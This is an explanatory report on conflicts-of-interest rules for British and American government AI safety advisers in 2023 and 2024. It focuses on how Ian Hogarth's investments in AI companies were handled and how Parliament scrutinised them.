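# Conflicts of interest among government AI safety advisers, 2023 to 2024

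## What counts as a conflict of interest, and the rules that applied

In 2023 and 2024 the British and American governments set up public bodies to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. They also appointed or consulted people who had invested in or worked for the companies that build such models, or who shared an outlook with many of the companies' staff. Journalists, legislators and reportedly some government employees asked whether those people could judge the companies fairly. The answer depends partly on the kind of tie and partly on which ethics rules applied to the person, which varied by country and type of post.

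British ministers founded the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), dates from November 2023 and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

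Both bodies had trouble hiring because few people in 2023 knew how to probe a large model for dangerous abilities. Many of those who did worked at the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models. Those companies paid far more than government pay scales allowed, and they controlled access to the models. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), the UK government reported that AI companies had promised early or priority access for safety research. It cited Hogarth's commercial experience and connections across the sector as reasons for choosing him as chair, though people would also ask whether those connections created a conflict of interest.

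### Conflicts, ties and remedies

A conflict of interest is a private interest that could improperly influence a public duty, or that a reasonable observer could think does so. Officials sort conflicts into actual, potential and perceived. An adviser who owns shares in a frontier developer has an actual conflict while she is helping to grade that developer's model. Her conflict is potential if her office has not tested the company yet but may do so next year. If she sold the shares last month and nobody published the sale, the conflict is perceived, because she has nothing left to gain but people who remember the shares can reasonably suspect otherwise. Publishing the sale would probably end the perceived conflict. Publication does much less for an actual conflict because the private interest remains.

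The public argument about AI advisers often failed to distinguish between financial ties, professional ties and intellectual commitments. A financial tie is a shareholding, fund stake, pay or grant that links an adviser to a company. Hogarth, a venture investor, had such holdings. A professional tie is a past, present or expected job, board seat or contract. Paul Christiano, whom the US AISI made its head of AI safety, had previously worked at OpenAI. An intellectual commitment is a settled view, or membership of a movement, that may shape judgement even when no money is involved. The usual example is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritises catastrophic risk from AI, and an adviser from that part may start out expecting to find danger.

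The remedy depends on the kind of conflict. Mitigation is the general word for any step that removes or contains a conflict. Divestment means selling or giving up an interest, and recusal means taking no part in a decision that touches one's own interest. Divestment can deal with a shareholding but not with a career. Recusal works for both, but a government that hires someone for their knowledge of a company and then keeps them away from that company loses much of what it hired them for. Straus (2023), in *Financial Disclosure in the U.S. Government*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service, adds waivers, blind or diversified trusts, reassignment and resignation. Except perhaps for resignation, none of these remedies does much about a conflict that comes from an adviser's worldview. The more natural response to that is to appoint people who disagree with one another.

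### The British rules

A British minister can bring in an outsider without open competition by making a direct appointment. The UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022), the policy in force during the period, defines this as a ministerial appointment to a non-statutory office, usually a short-term advisory one. Appointees are office holders, not civil servants, and have no contract of employment. The independent Commissioner for Public Appointments has no remit over them. They owe a duty of confidentiality and must follow the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and the Seven Principles of Public Life, a general list that includes integrity, objectivity and openness.

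The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, fitted this category a little awkwardly. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (DSIT, 2024) describes him as a direct appointee of the Secretary of State, and the 2022 policy forbids departments to delegate executive authority to direct appointees. Yet the UK government had announced that he and the Taskforce would operate with "delegated authority" and take decisions quickly. The two are compatible if civil servants formally took the decisions while the chair steered them. Even so, rules written for advisers applied to someone with more influence than most advisers have.

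The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies* (2019) contains the main British rules. Members must ensure that no conflict arises, or could reasonably seem to arise, between their public duties and their private interests, "financial or otherwise". At a minimum, they must publicly declare any relevant interests, including those of close family, usually in a published register of interests. The register should generally include all financial interests, along with any other interest that a member of the public, acting reasonably, would think might influence the member's words, actions or decisions. Members must withdraw from both the discussion and the decision on any matter in which they have a financial interest, but need to do so for a non-financial interest only where it might suggest a danger of bias.

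The Code requires a public declaration of interests. The UK government's 2022 policy on direct appointments binds appointees to the Code but has them declare their interests to the department "in confidence". A department could therefore cite the policy to keep an adviser's holdings private, and a critic could cite the Code to demand a register, both with some justification. The government has since favoured departmental discretion. Under the model terms in its *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), appointees declare interests to the department, which decides whether to publish any of them. The terms add that the department may have to release information on potential conflicts under the Freedom of Information Act.

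The 2022 policy left "departments" to decide whether a conflict was tolerable and named no official. The UK government's *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments* specifies an official for high-profile cases. The permanent secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, must be content that the appointee has no actual conflict and that suitable mitigations cover any reasonably perceived one, or the appointment should not go ahead. The UK government guidance of 2026, which postdates the appointments of 2023 and 2024, sets a softer test. The permanent secretary sends the Secretary of State an assessment of the risks, conflicts and mitigations, and the minister judges whether the conflicts "can be managed appropriately".

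A good register would let a reader follow how each interest was assessed. The UK government's *Non-executive board member declaration of interests process* provides for such a record for non-executive members of departmental boards. It covers each interest's relevance to the department's work, whether the conflict is potential, perceived or actual, and any agreed mitigation, and it is updated twice a year. DSIT published nothing similar for its direct appointees until 14 October 2024, when it opened its public collection, *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024), almost sixteen months after the government named the Taskforce's chair.

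The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown servants* cover jobs that civil servants, special advisers, diplomats and members of the armed forces take after leaving. The rules apply for two years after departure for the senior civil service and one year for lower grades. One aim is to avoid suspicion that a job is "a reward for past favours". The rules would cover a researcher whom the Taskforce employed as a civil servant, but apparently not a direct appointee, who is not a civil servant. The Cabinet Office code says only that direct appointees must follow their own body's rules on future employment, and that each body should have such rules. Their duty not to disclose confidential information continues after they leave.

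### The American rules

In the United States, Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute, bars executive-branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part. Under the statute, an employee's interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation the employee serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom the employee is negotiating a job. An official who owns no shares can therefore break the law by advising on a contract with a company while negotiating a job there.

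Under the statute, an employee who owns shares can keep them and stay out of the matter, sell them and take part, or ask for a waiver. To grant an ordinary waiver, the appointing official must decide in writing and in advance that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the employee's integrity. For certain members of advisory committees, the official may instead certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Agencies must release copies of these waivers on request, with some redactions, so outsiders can check them if they know to ask.

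Section 208 does not cover a job that someone has simply left, but an impartiality rule in title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations can (section 2635.502, *Personal and business relationships*, 2025). The rule applies when an employee has a "covered relationship" with a party to a specific matter. Covered relationships include those with any organisation for which the employee worked, consulted or served as a director within the last year. If a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the employee's impartiality, the employee should not participate without clearance from the agency. The regulation expressly excludes the employee's reputation for honesty from this judgment. In the regulation's example, an engineer leaves an electronics company for the Federal Aviation Administration and cuts every financial tie, but he would still be right to think that handling a contract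 involving his old firm raises a question about his impartiality.

The rule applies for one year after an employee resigns from a former employer. A scientist who left a developer two years before joining the government therefore has no covered relationship on that ground, although a catch-all clause lets employees raise other circumstances that worry them. The sections of the Code of Federal Regulations beginning with *Overview* extend the period to two years if the former employer, after learning of the government job, made a special payment of more than $10,000 outside its normal pay schemes. The rule also covers only matters with named parties. Presumably, an agreement to test one company's model would qualify and general guidance on how to test any model would not, since the regulation treats safety legislation affecting all employers as having no specific parties.

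The third limit is that the agency can authorise the employee to take part anyway, if the government's interest in having that person outweighs the doubts. One factor it may weigh is how hard it would be to give the work to somebody else, which will often favour authorisation in a field with so few experts. The agency need not put the authorisation in writing unless the employee asks, and most employees need not file a written recusal, so a missing document proves very little either way. The Office of Government Ethics reissued these standards in May 2024 (*Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees*, 2024), but the one-year limit on former employers applied both before and after.

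The American position on intellectual commitments is fairly clear. According to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, nothing in the impartiality rule should be taken to suggest that employees should stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. Straus quotes a 1958 congressional staff report to similar effect, that loyalty to a church, a union or a party does not in itself disqualify anyone from government service. However, active participation in an organisation, for instance as an official or spokesperson, creates a covered relationship, while paying dues or donating does not. An effective altruist who only gives money would fall outside the rule, but one who helped to run an effective altruist organisation could fall inside it when that organisation was a party to the matter. The British test is looser, because the Code has no fixed list of "non-financial"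 interests and the reasonable member of the public might well regard a leading role in a movement as one.

How much the public can learn depends on an official's rank. Senior officials file Form 278e, which is open to the public, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Public Financial Disclosure*. According to Straus, these are broadly officials paid above the top grade of the main federal scale (GS-15) or at least 120 per cent of that grade's minimum, as well as those in confidential or policy-making posts. Less senior staff with sensitive duties, such as awarding contracts or grants, file Form 450. This form omits the value of assets, and the public cannot see it, according to the Office's *Confidential Financial Disclosure*. Outsiders may therefore be unable to confirm that an official has disclosed everything the law requires.

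Most members of federal advisory committees fall into one of two further categories. *Advisory Committee Members*, an archived federal ethics page, defines a special government employee as someone who does temporary work for no more than 130 days in any 365, paid or unpaid, and offers individual judgement on the government's behalf. A representative speaks for an outside group. The Department of Commerce's *Designation of Federal Advisory Committees SGEs vs Representatives* (2017) lists the rules for each. Special government employees file the confidential form, are subject to most ethics rules, including the financial one, and may not be registered lobbyists. Representatives file nothing, may be lobbyists, and are exempt from the employee ethics rules except for a ban on misusing government resources or their committee position. The lighter rules make sense because nobody expects an industry's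 delegate to be neutral about the industry, but only if the public understands that the member is there as a delegate.

Section 209 of the same title of the U.S. Code bars anyone other than the government from paying or topping up an executive-branch employee's salary for government work. It exempts special government employees and people who serve without compensation, so whether a foundation or company may lawfully pay a fellow's salary depends on the terms on which the agency took the fellow on.

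### Four questions for each case

Four questions apply to each of these appointments. The first is whether the tie was money, a job, a shared outlook or some mixture, since a complaint about one is not evidence of another. The second is who knew about the tie and when, because a declaration to a permanent secretary in June is a different kind of disclosure from a public register entry the following year. The third is how the department or agency responded, whether by divestment, recusal, a waiver or nothing. The fourth is whether an outsider could check any of this. Under the rules of 2023 and 2024, an adviser could fully satisfy the first three and the public would still have to rely on the government's account.

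## Ian Hogarth's investments and how they were handled

Ian Hogarth was a venture investor with stakes in several companies that the Taskforce might test or buy from. He gave up the most awkward of these holdings, on terms meant to stop him profiting from his time in office. He kept his job as a venture investor, under safeguards that were looser and much harder for outsiders to check.

Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, took a master's degree specialising in machine learning and co-founded Songkick, a concert service. According to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?*, he also co-founded Plural, a venture capital firm for experienced founders starting their own companies. Since 2018 he has co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual review of the field. Tech Monitor put his investments at more than 50 AI start-ups, and ITPro at over 40 start-ups, not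 all of them in AI. Both outlets attributed the whole portfolio to Plural, which is probably wrong because the government referred to his "personal holdings" when it announced his appointment.

Tech Monitor also noted that Hogarth, an investor in the industry, had criticised how fast companies were developing advanced AI. His criticism may slightly reassure anyone worried that shareholders go easy on their own companies, but it is not an adequate substitute for selling the shares.

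The government named Hogarth chair on 18 June 2023. The post seems to have been unpaid. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question about pay, Murray (2025) listed the role, dates and time commitment of DSIT's current direct appointees but gave no salary for any of them. By then Hogarth's post took ten days a year. DSIT let him keep his paid job, as most people would have to if they took an unpaid post.

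### The four companies in scope

When the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment, it said he had agreed to sell "personal holdings in companies building foundation models or foundation model safety tools". Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data. The government did not name the companies, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists four in its register of his interests, first published in October 2024: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera.

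Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, and Stability AI, the London company behind the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion, both clearly build foundation models. Lakera, a Swiss company, sells software that protects applications built on language models against malicious prompts, so it belongs with the safety tools. Conjecture, a London start-up, also fits best under safety because it did research on keeping powerful AI systems under human control, although it built AI products of its own.

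The case against the chair owning Anthropic shares is that he can influence decisions that could cost the company's shareholders money. For example, if the Taskforce found that a new Claude model gave useful help to someone making a biological weapon, he could influence how urgently officials raised this with Anthropic, how much they published, and whether they asked for a delay.

Recusal would not have solved this problem. A chair with Anthropic shares also has an interest in the results for every competitor, because a harsh report on an OpenAI model helps Anthropic. Hogarth would have had to withdraw from most of the Taskforce's testing.

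Shares in the safety companies create the opposite conflict. Lakera's owners gain when people believe that language models are insecure, because worried customers buy protection. A chair who owned Lakera shares would therefore have had a reason to publicise alarming results. Hogarth held both kinds of share, but the public could not rely on the two incentives cancelling out, because it did not know how much he held in each company.

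Later events made the Anthropic holding look even more important. In February 2025 the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The same press release gave the institute its new name and quoted Hogarth as its chair. A different unit in DSIT had negotiated the deal, but it would still have looked bad if the institute's chair had owned Anthropic shares. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and security experts widely cited its findings. A chair who owned part of Anthropic that month would have had an actual and very large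 conflict of interest.

### What Hogarth agreed to do

Sarah Munby, then the permanent secretary at DSIT, negotiated the terms with Hogarth. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Munby (2023) wrote that they had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail and were choosing a mitigation for each, depending on the nature of the business and of his stake. The two signed a joint statement, which Munby declined to release because it was commercially sensitive. DSIT later published only a summary of the agreement's "principal requirements".

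Hogarth could not hold investments directly related to the Taskforce's work, so he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. The sales removed his personal financial conflict. He no longer stood to gain financially from a favourable report on Claude, so readers don't have to trust his character to rule out that motive.

The timing is less satisfactory, because Hogarth agreed to sell before he started but, The New York Times reports, sold the Anthropic stake after he joined. On 19 October 2023, four months after Hogarth started and two weeks before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Munby was still writing of "putting in place" the mitigations. Hogarth quite possibly owned some in-scope shares while helping to prepare that summit, although the pricing rule described below limited what he could gain from them.

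He also sold his shares in Faculty, a London company that supplies AI software and consultancy, including to government departments. DSIT judged Faculty to be out of scope and has not explained why he sold the shares anyway. The register mentions no contract between Faculty and the Taskforce, and its entry for procurements reads "None declared". The most likely explanation is that Faculty, which already builds AI systems for the public sector, could easily have bid to help with testing, and Hogarth would then have had to stay out of the decision. Matt Clifford, another of the government's AI advisers, also sold his Faculty shares, according to the UK government's register of his interests. This suggests that officials considered the shares sensitive for advisers to own.

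If the Taskforce paid Faculty for work during this period, "out of scope" was a poor description. It would have meant only that the Taskforce did not examine Faculty's products, but a shareholder could benefit at least as directly from the Taskforce's payments to the company.

Stability AI is the exception among the four. Hogarth kept his shares and, in the department's words, "made arrangements such that he will receive no personal financial gain" from them. DSIT has not described the arrangements. He might, for example, have promised any proceeds to charity or signed the economic rights over to someone else. DSIT also has not explained why he did not sell. The reason may be ordinary, since shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The owner needs a willing buyer and often the consent of the company or its other investors.

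This arrangement limits the conflict but does not fully remove it. If it is binding, it removes the main concern, his profit motive. But "personal" gain does not obviously cover a benefit to a relative or to a cause he cares about, and it is not known who would receive the money. He also remained a shareholder in a company within the Taskforce's scope, and someone who knew only that could reasonably perceive a conflict.

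The terms also required Hogarth, as chair, to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and barred him from sharing non-public information from the role with his outside interests.

The recusal covers only procurement. It does not cover choosing which models to test, deciding what to publish or advising ministers on safety standards, and much of the chair's influence lay in work of that sort. The Cabinet Office's wider rule on financial interests also bound him, and the unpublished joint statement may repeat it. On the published terms alone, however, he could have taken part in the institute's work outside procurement even when it involved a company that he part-owned and that DSIT had classed as out of scope.

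### The June 2023 price

Selling private shares can take months, and Hogarth was already working as chair during that time. He would ordinarily have gained if the price rose before he sold, so the agreement fixed the price of the shares he sold at their value when he became chair.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Hogarth's stake in a company is worth £100,000 in June 2023 and £300,000 by the time he finds a buyer. In an ordinary sale he would receive £300,000, including £200,000 gained while he was chair, some of it perhaps because his own organisation had praised the company or alarmed the public about its rivals. Under the rule he receives £100,000. Nothing he does in office can increase that amount, so the incentive disappears when he takes the job rather than months later when he completes the sale.

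This is a good rule, and stricter than a plain promise to sell. It lets him keep any profit from before his appointment. If he had paid £20,000 for the stake, he would still make £80,000, which seems fair because he had no public power over the company at the time.

The rule works less well when prices fall. Suppose the stake drops from £100,000 to £40,000. DSIT's wording would still set the price at £100,000, but no ordinary buyer would pay that for shares worth £40,000. If Hogarth had to accept the lower figure, then until the sale he stood to lose from bad news about the company and had a reason to prevent it. DSIT says the rule was meant to ensure that he received "no economic benefit" from events after his appointment, a purpose that covers gains but not losses. Given how investors were pricing AI companies at the time, this was probably a minor problem for the Anthropic shares but may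 have been a real one for the smaller companies.

A buyer who pays £100,000 for shares worth £300,000 gains £200,000. If the buyer was a charity, few people would object. If the buyer was one of Hogarth's friends or business partners, the profit that he could not take went to somebody close to him. If the company bought back its own shares, a business within the Taskforce's scope got a large discount from the Taskforce's chair. Nothing suggests that either of the last two happened, but an outsider cannot rule them out because the register omits the buyers' names, the dates of the sales, the value of the stakes and who kept any gain.

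The missing sale dates are the most important of these omissions. If Hogarth sold within a few weeks, the June price and the market price were probably close, leaving hardly any gain for anyone to keep, but if he sold a year later, the difference could have been large. NTV's *İngiltere hükümetindeki görevi için hissesini satmıştı. Milyonlarca doları kaçırdı* (2026), a Turkish news report, puts the Anthropic sale in 2023 but gives no month. Publishing the date of each sale would have given the public a good deal of information while revealing very little about Hogarth's finances.

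The Anthropic sale later became well known for what it cost him. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the company, worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth told the newspaper that selling was "expensive" and, because he had a mortgage, "wasn't a trivial decision at all". When Anthropic floated on the stock market that November, its value passed $2 trillion, according to NTV. HuffPost Greece's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια* cites an estimate by *The Times* that the sale had cost him at least $10 million.

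Almost all of the growth behind that estimate came after 2023, so Hogarth missed it by selling at all, and the pricing rule had little to do with it. The estimate is also not evidence that he once had a large stake. Anthropic's total value rose roughly five hundredfold between early 2023 and the flotation, so on a crude calculation, shares worth $10 million at the flotation would have been worth about $20,000 in early 2023. The true starting figure would be higher, because a company that keeps issuing new shares dilutes its early investors, and *The Times* gave its estimate as a minimum. Even so, the conflict DSIT faced in June 2023 may have involved a fairly modest sum.

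Even a small stake in Anthropic could have become a very serious conflict. In June 2023 nobody knew how much the company would be worth, and an official who keeps a small stake in a fast-growing company may find a few years later that most of his wealth depends on it. Hogarth's own explanation had more to do with public trust. HuffPost Greece reports that he said in a podcast interview that someone who helps shape the rules for AI should not own shares in a large company those rules might affect, and that he did not think the British public would accept it. NTV, citing the *Daily Mail*, adds that examples of corruption during the pandemic had influenced him.

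### What remained at Plural

DSIT states that Hogarth would continue his normal business activities while chair, including his duties to Plural, a venture firm where he is a general partner. General partners choose which companies a firm's funds buy and sell. They usually also receive a share of the profits, often about a fifth, so they can profit from a company without personally owning shares in it. Hogarth's sale of his personal holdings did not remove this potential for profit.

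The agreement therefore included separate terms for Plural, under which Hogarth would recuse himself from the firm's decisions to buy or sell shares in any company directly within the institute's scope. This stops him from using what he learns in government to trade in those companies, or from appearing to. For example, if he knows that a start-up's safety software has just failed the institute's tests, he cannot vote for Plural to sell its shares before the news comes out.

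This recusal keeps Hogarth out of discussions about an in-scope company at Plural, but it does not keep him out when the institute's staff discuss the same company, unless they are considering a purchase. For the institute's other discussions, the public has to rely on the Cabinet Office's general code or on the joint statement, which it cannot read. A critic would probably care more about the institute's meetings than Plural's, because he exercises public power at the institute.

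The same sentence of the register also covers "any direct economic interest in such companies". Its tangled grammar allows two readings. Hogarth may have given up his share of any profit that Plural makes from an in-scope company, which would remove most of the remaining conflict. Or he may only have agreed to stay out of decisions about such interests, in which case he could still profit from them. The first reading fits better with the rest of the agreement, which bars him from holding in-scope investments. DSIT has not said publicly whether Plural owned any in-scope companies, so the difference may not have mattered in practice.

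The terms make an exception where Hogarth is a "minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle". This means he may invest in a fund that other people run, and stay invested even if the fund buys shares in an in-scope company. The exception is sensible enough, because a small investor in someone else's fund cannot tell the manager what to buy, may not know what the fund owns and often cannot withdraw early. Venture investors commonly hold such stakes in one another's funds. Clifford's register, for instance, lists Plural Platform among the private funds in which he has invested.

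But the exception depends on how much control he has, not on how much he might gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he owns 2 per cent of an outside fund that holds £10 million of shares in a frontier developer. He could keep his £200,000 portion of those shares, even though he would have had to sell the direct stake in the earlier example, which was worth half as much. DSIT has not published what counts as a minority, whether there is any limit on value, or whether Hogarth had such holdings.

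Most of his other interests carried no restrictions. According to DSIT, he declared a number of investments to the permanent secretary that she judged outside the institute's scope, and these needed no mitigation. DSIT does not name these investments, but it does list his directorships, which include Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that he chairs; Proxima Fusion, which works on fusion energy; Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content; and Oriole Networks, which develops optical networking for AI data centres. His wife runs Supercritical, a carbon removal start-up, and has investments of her own that DSIT judged out of scope and does not name.

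Classing such companies as out of scope is defensible, since the institute does not test networking equipment, but some of them sell to the AI industry, compete with products built on frontier models or depend on them, so their prospects change when a new model arrives. The chair of the institute may learn what the next model can do months before other investors do. If he discovers that it will do most of what an out-of-scope start-up sells, he has no duty to recuse himself when Plural considers buying the start-up. He can argue against the deal without revealing any secret, or be less keen on it than he would have been. The Cabinet Office's code forbids board members to misuse official information for personal gain, but nobody could detect a breach like this, and he might not notice it himself.

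This is the largest conflict that the agreement left in place, and probably nobody could have removed it while Hogarth stayed at Plural. DSIT could have insisted that he leave the firm or stop investing in AI altogether, but it would very likely have lost him, because hardly any active investor would do that for an unpaid post. DSIT evidently thought the arrangement was worth it, which was reasonable given how few people in 2023 had his knowledge of the industry. It is harder to see why the names of the out-of-scope companies had to stay private. Plural may have had commercial reasons for withholding some of them, but without the names the public cannot check DSIT's decisions about which companies were in scope, and the whole agreement depends on those decisions.

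Which investments were relevant to the Taskforce's work could also change. Munby promised regular checks as the Taskforce's programme developed, and the programme did change, most visibly in February 2025, when the institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. A cyber-security start-up that looked irrelevant in June 2023 might have looked relevant by then. DSIT updated the register two weeks after the name change. The updated version still lists the four companies within the original Taskforce's scope, and it does not record whether anyone had reviewed the others.

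### Reappointments and an unclear ending

DSIT appointed Hogarth three times. His first term ran from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024. MLex, citing a government transparency register, reported that he was due to leave then, but he stayed for a second term, which lasted until 9 February 2025. His third ran from 10 February to 9 December 2025. Murray's written answer of 18 December 2025 lists the post among appointments "that have now ended".

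In 2026, however, people went on calling him the chair. The AI Security Institute calls him "our Chair" on its website. The New York Times described him as chair in May, and NTV still did so in November. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete had become the institute's director, but mentioned no change of chair. DSIT's register shows no fourth term, and the government does not appear to have announced one. According to another written answer, *Ministers* (Thomas-Symonds, 2026), official guidance requires departments to announce direct ministerial appointments publicly, generally when they make them. Perhaps ministers renewed his term without announcing it, or perhaps he has kept the title informally. The earlier written answer is the firmest evidence about his formal status in December 2025, but it cannot rule out a later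 appointment.

Whether Hogarth is still chair affects the safeguards, because the published terms on Plural apply "during his appointment as chair". If the appointment has ended, he can again take part in Plural's decisions about frontier developers, and can presumably buy their shares himself. Munby told the Lords committee that the standard business appointment rules would apply at the end of Hogarth's term, although those rules do not clearly cover direct appointees. No published decision shows how the rules were applied to him.

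If Hogarth is still the chair, it is unclear who is responsible for overseeing his agreement. He made it with the permanent secretary of DSIT, which the government has since merged into a new department for business, innovation, science and trade, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Neither the new department nor that office has published a new version of the agreement.

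## The House of Lords committee's demand for disclosure

Most of what the public knows about Hogarth's agreement comes from the register that DSIT published in October 2024, sixteen months after he became chair. During those months, a committee in each house of Parliament asked what he had agreed to do. Both committees objected to having to trust an arrangement that very few people had seen, but neither opposed his appointment or accused him of wrongdoing.

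### The hearing of 12 September 2023

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in July 2023. Hogarth, three months into the job, was one of four witnesses at its first public hearing. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, raised his conflicts of interest after a discussion of how the Taskforce would spend its £100 million.

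In the Communications and Digital Committee's official transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Stowell said that conflicts were inevitable when the government recruited from industry, and acceptable as long as somebody managed them. She asked how DSIT was managing Ian Hogarth's, "particularly the business that is still investing in new technologies", presumably meaning his venture firm, Plural.

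Hogarth answered about his own portfolio. He had been an active investor in some of the companies concerned, which had worried him more than anything else about taking the job. At the start, he and Sarah Munby, the permanent secretary, had reviewed all his investments, identified those within the Taskforce's scope and agreed on mitigations such as divestment. He called this "reasonably expensive" and saw "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable stakes. He did not mention Plural, the part of the question that Stowell had stressed, and she did not press him. A follow-up question would have been worth asking, because the terms covering Plural turned out to be the loosest part of the agreement.

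Neither of them named a company in this exchange, although Hogarth owned shares in Stability AI, whose head of public policy, Ben Brooks, was giving evidence alongside him. Brooks had told the peers earlier that afternoon that his company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. A company can properly praise a new official, but most listeners would want to know that the official owned part of the company. DSIT did not list Stability AI among Hogarth's investments until thirteen months later.

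Stowell then argued that the more people could see of how DSIT had handled Hogarth's conflicts, the better protected he would be. She said she might write to the Secretary of State if the department had published nothing, and Hogarth said he would welcome that. He did not object to publication, but he wanted to delay it because the investments were in commercial organisations, and their handling of the sales was "a reason for waiting until it is all done". This was a fair request if the sales would take a few weeks, but Stowell did not ask how long they would take.

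### Letters and a private meeting

On 22 September, ten days after the hearing, Stowell wrote to Munby instead of the minister. The committee published the letter that day as *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2023). She wanted further information on the steps DSIT had taken.

Munby replied on 19 October. She would not release the joint statement she and Hogarth had signed, because it was commercially sensitive. Instead, she offered a summary of the department's approach and a meeting to discuss the steps in more detail.

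The summary was mostly about procedure. Munby explained that the Taskforce followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of DSIT, and that she had carried out a full review of Hogarth's potential conflicts. She did not mention the divestment the government had announced in June, name any company, or give a number of holdings or a completion date. Her letter showed that a signed document existed, but it added almost nothing to the June press release about what Hogarth would give up.

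Munby called the whole statement "commercially sensitive". Some of it presumably was, such as the size of a stake in a private company. Other parts can't have been, such as his promise to keep the Taskforce's information confidential, which DSIT eventually published without apparent difficulty. Her letter did not offer a redacted version.

During this correspondence, on 26 October, the Prime Minister announced that the Taskforce would become the UK AI Safety Institute. In a letter to Stowell, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Secretary of State Michelle Donelan (2023) described the change as a move to "a more permanent structure". Hogarth stayed on as chair, so the agreement he and Munby had made for a temporary taskforce now applied to his role at a lasting institution.

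The committee accepted Munby's offer and met her in private. Stowell wrote to her again on 30 November, in another *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby* (2023). The committee later cited this letter for its argument that openness at the outset would help appointees answer questions about their finances. The meeting probably came before the letter. If so, hearing the details in confidence had not persuaded Stowell that they need not be published.

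### The Commons committee asks the same question

Donelan and Munby appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December 2023. Stephen Metcalfe, one of the MPs, declared that he co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI and said he should have done so earlier. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, then asked what DSIT had done about Hogarth's conflicts and any that his colleagues might have.

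According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Donelan replied that the people who understood the most advanced models could supposedly fit into one train carriage. Experts who knew the industry would naturally have some conflicts, and people without any would probably know nothing about AI. This is a good argument for appointing someone like Hogarth, but not for keeping his terms private. A department that cannot avoid conflicts arguably has more reason than most to explain how it handles them.

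Munby then gave the MPs more detail than she had put in her letter to the Lords. DSIT had begun by defining the Taskforce's scope, and Hogarth had agreed to sell all his holdings within it. She also disclosed that the price was fixed at the date of his appointment. She had personally gone through every line of his portfolio with him and was "absolutely satisfied" with the result. She had no obvious reason to leave the pricing rule out of the October letter, since disclosing it would not have identified any company or shown how much Hogarth owned.

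Long Bailey asked whether DSIT would publish a declaration of outside interests for the institute's leaders. Munby said the department would not usually depart from its normal practice for civil servants and public appointments. He said it might provide further details once the sales were complete, but would not give running updates on individual shareholdings because in some cases these could be "market moving". Long Bailey concluded that MPs would just have to take Munby's word for it. Munby replied that this "is ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works".

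This was candid, and it fairly describes how departments treat most civil servants. But Hogarth was a direct appointee, and the rules for direct appointees could be cited to support either secrecy or publication, so "normal practice" did not settle the matter.

Munby's point about running updates also did not address what Long Bailey had asked for. A declaration can list the companies someone has an interest in without reporting each sale as it happens. MPs' own register works roughly this way, and so did the register that DSIT published for Hogarth ten months later.

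### A public statement within six months

The Lords committee's February report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), has eight paragraphs on conflicts of interest and uses Hogarth's post as its example. The committee noted that he and his "investment platform" had invested extensively in businesses directly connected with the policy he would be leading, citing his personal website and a page about Conjecture on Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies. Conjecture was one of the four in-scope companies that DSIT had declined to name, so at least part of what the department withheld was apparently easy to find online.

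The committee commended Hogarth's commitment to public service and acknowledged that it had cost him money. It added that it was "reassured by the seriousness with which Government treats these issues", but it did not say that the conflicts had been resolved or that it approved of the terms.

The committee also wrote that there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in government policy. It objected to those changes. Stowell (2024) later told Donelan in a letter that the committee thought ministers had given too much weight to a "high-stakes view" of the dangers between April 2023 and January 2024. Hogarth was chair for most of that period, and the committee could easily have hinted that his investments had played a part. It took care not to, which counts in his favour. However, it described no investigation of the question, so its statement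 is best read as confirming that nobody had alleged a link, which is weaker than finding that there was none.

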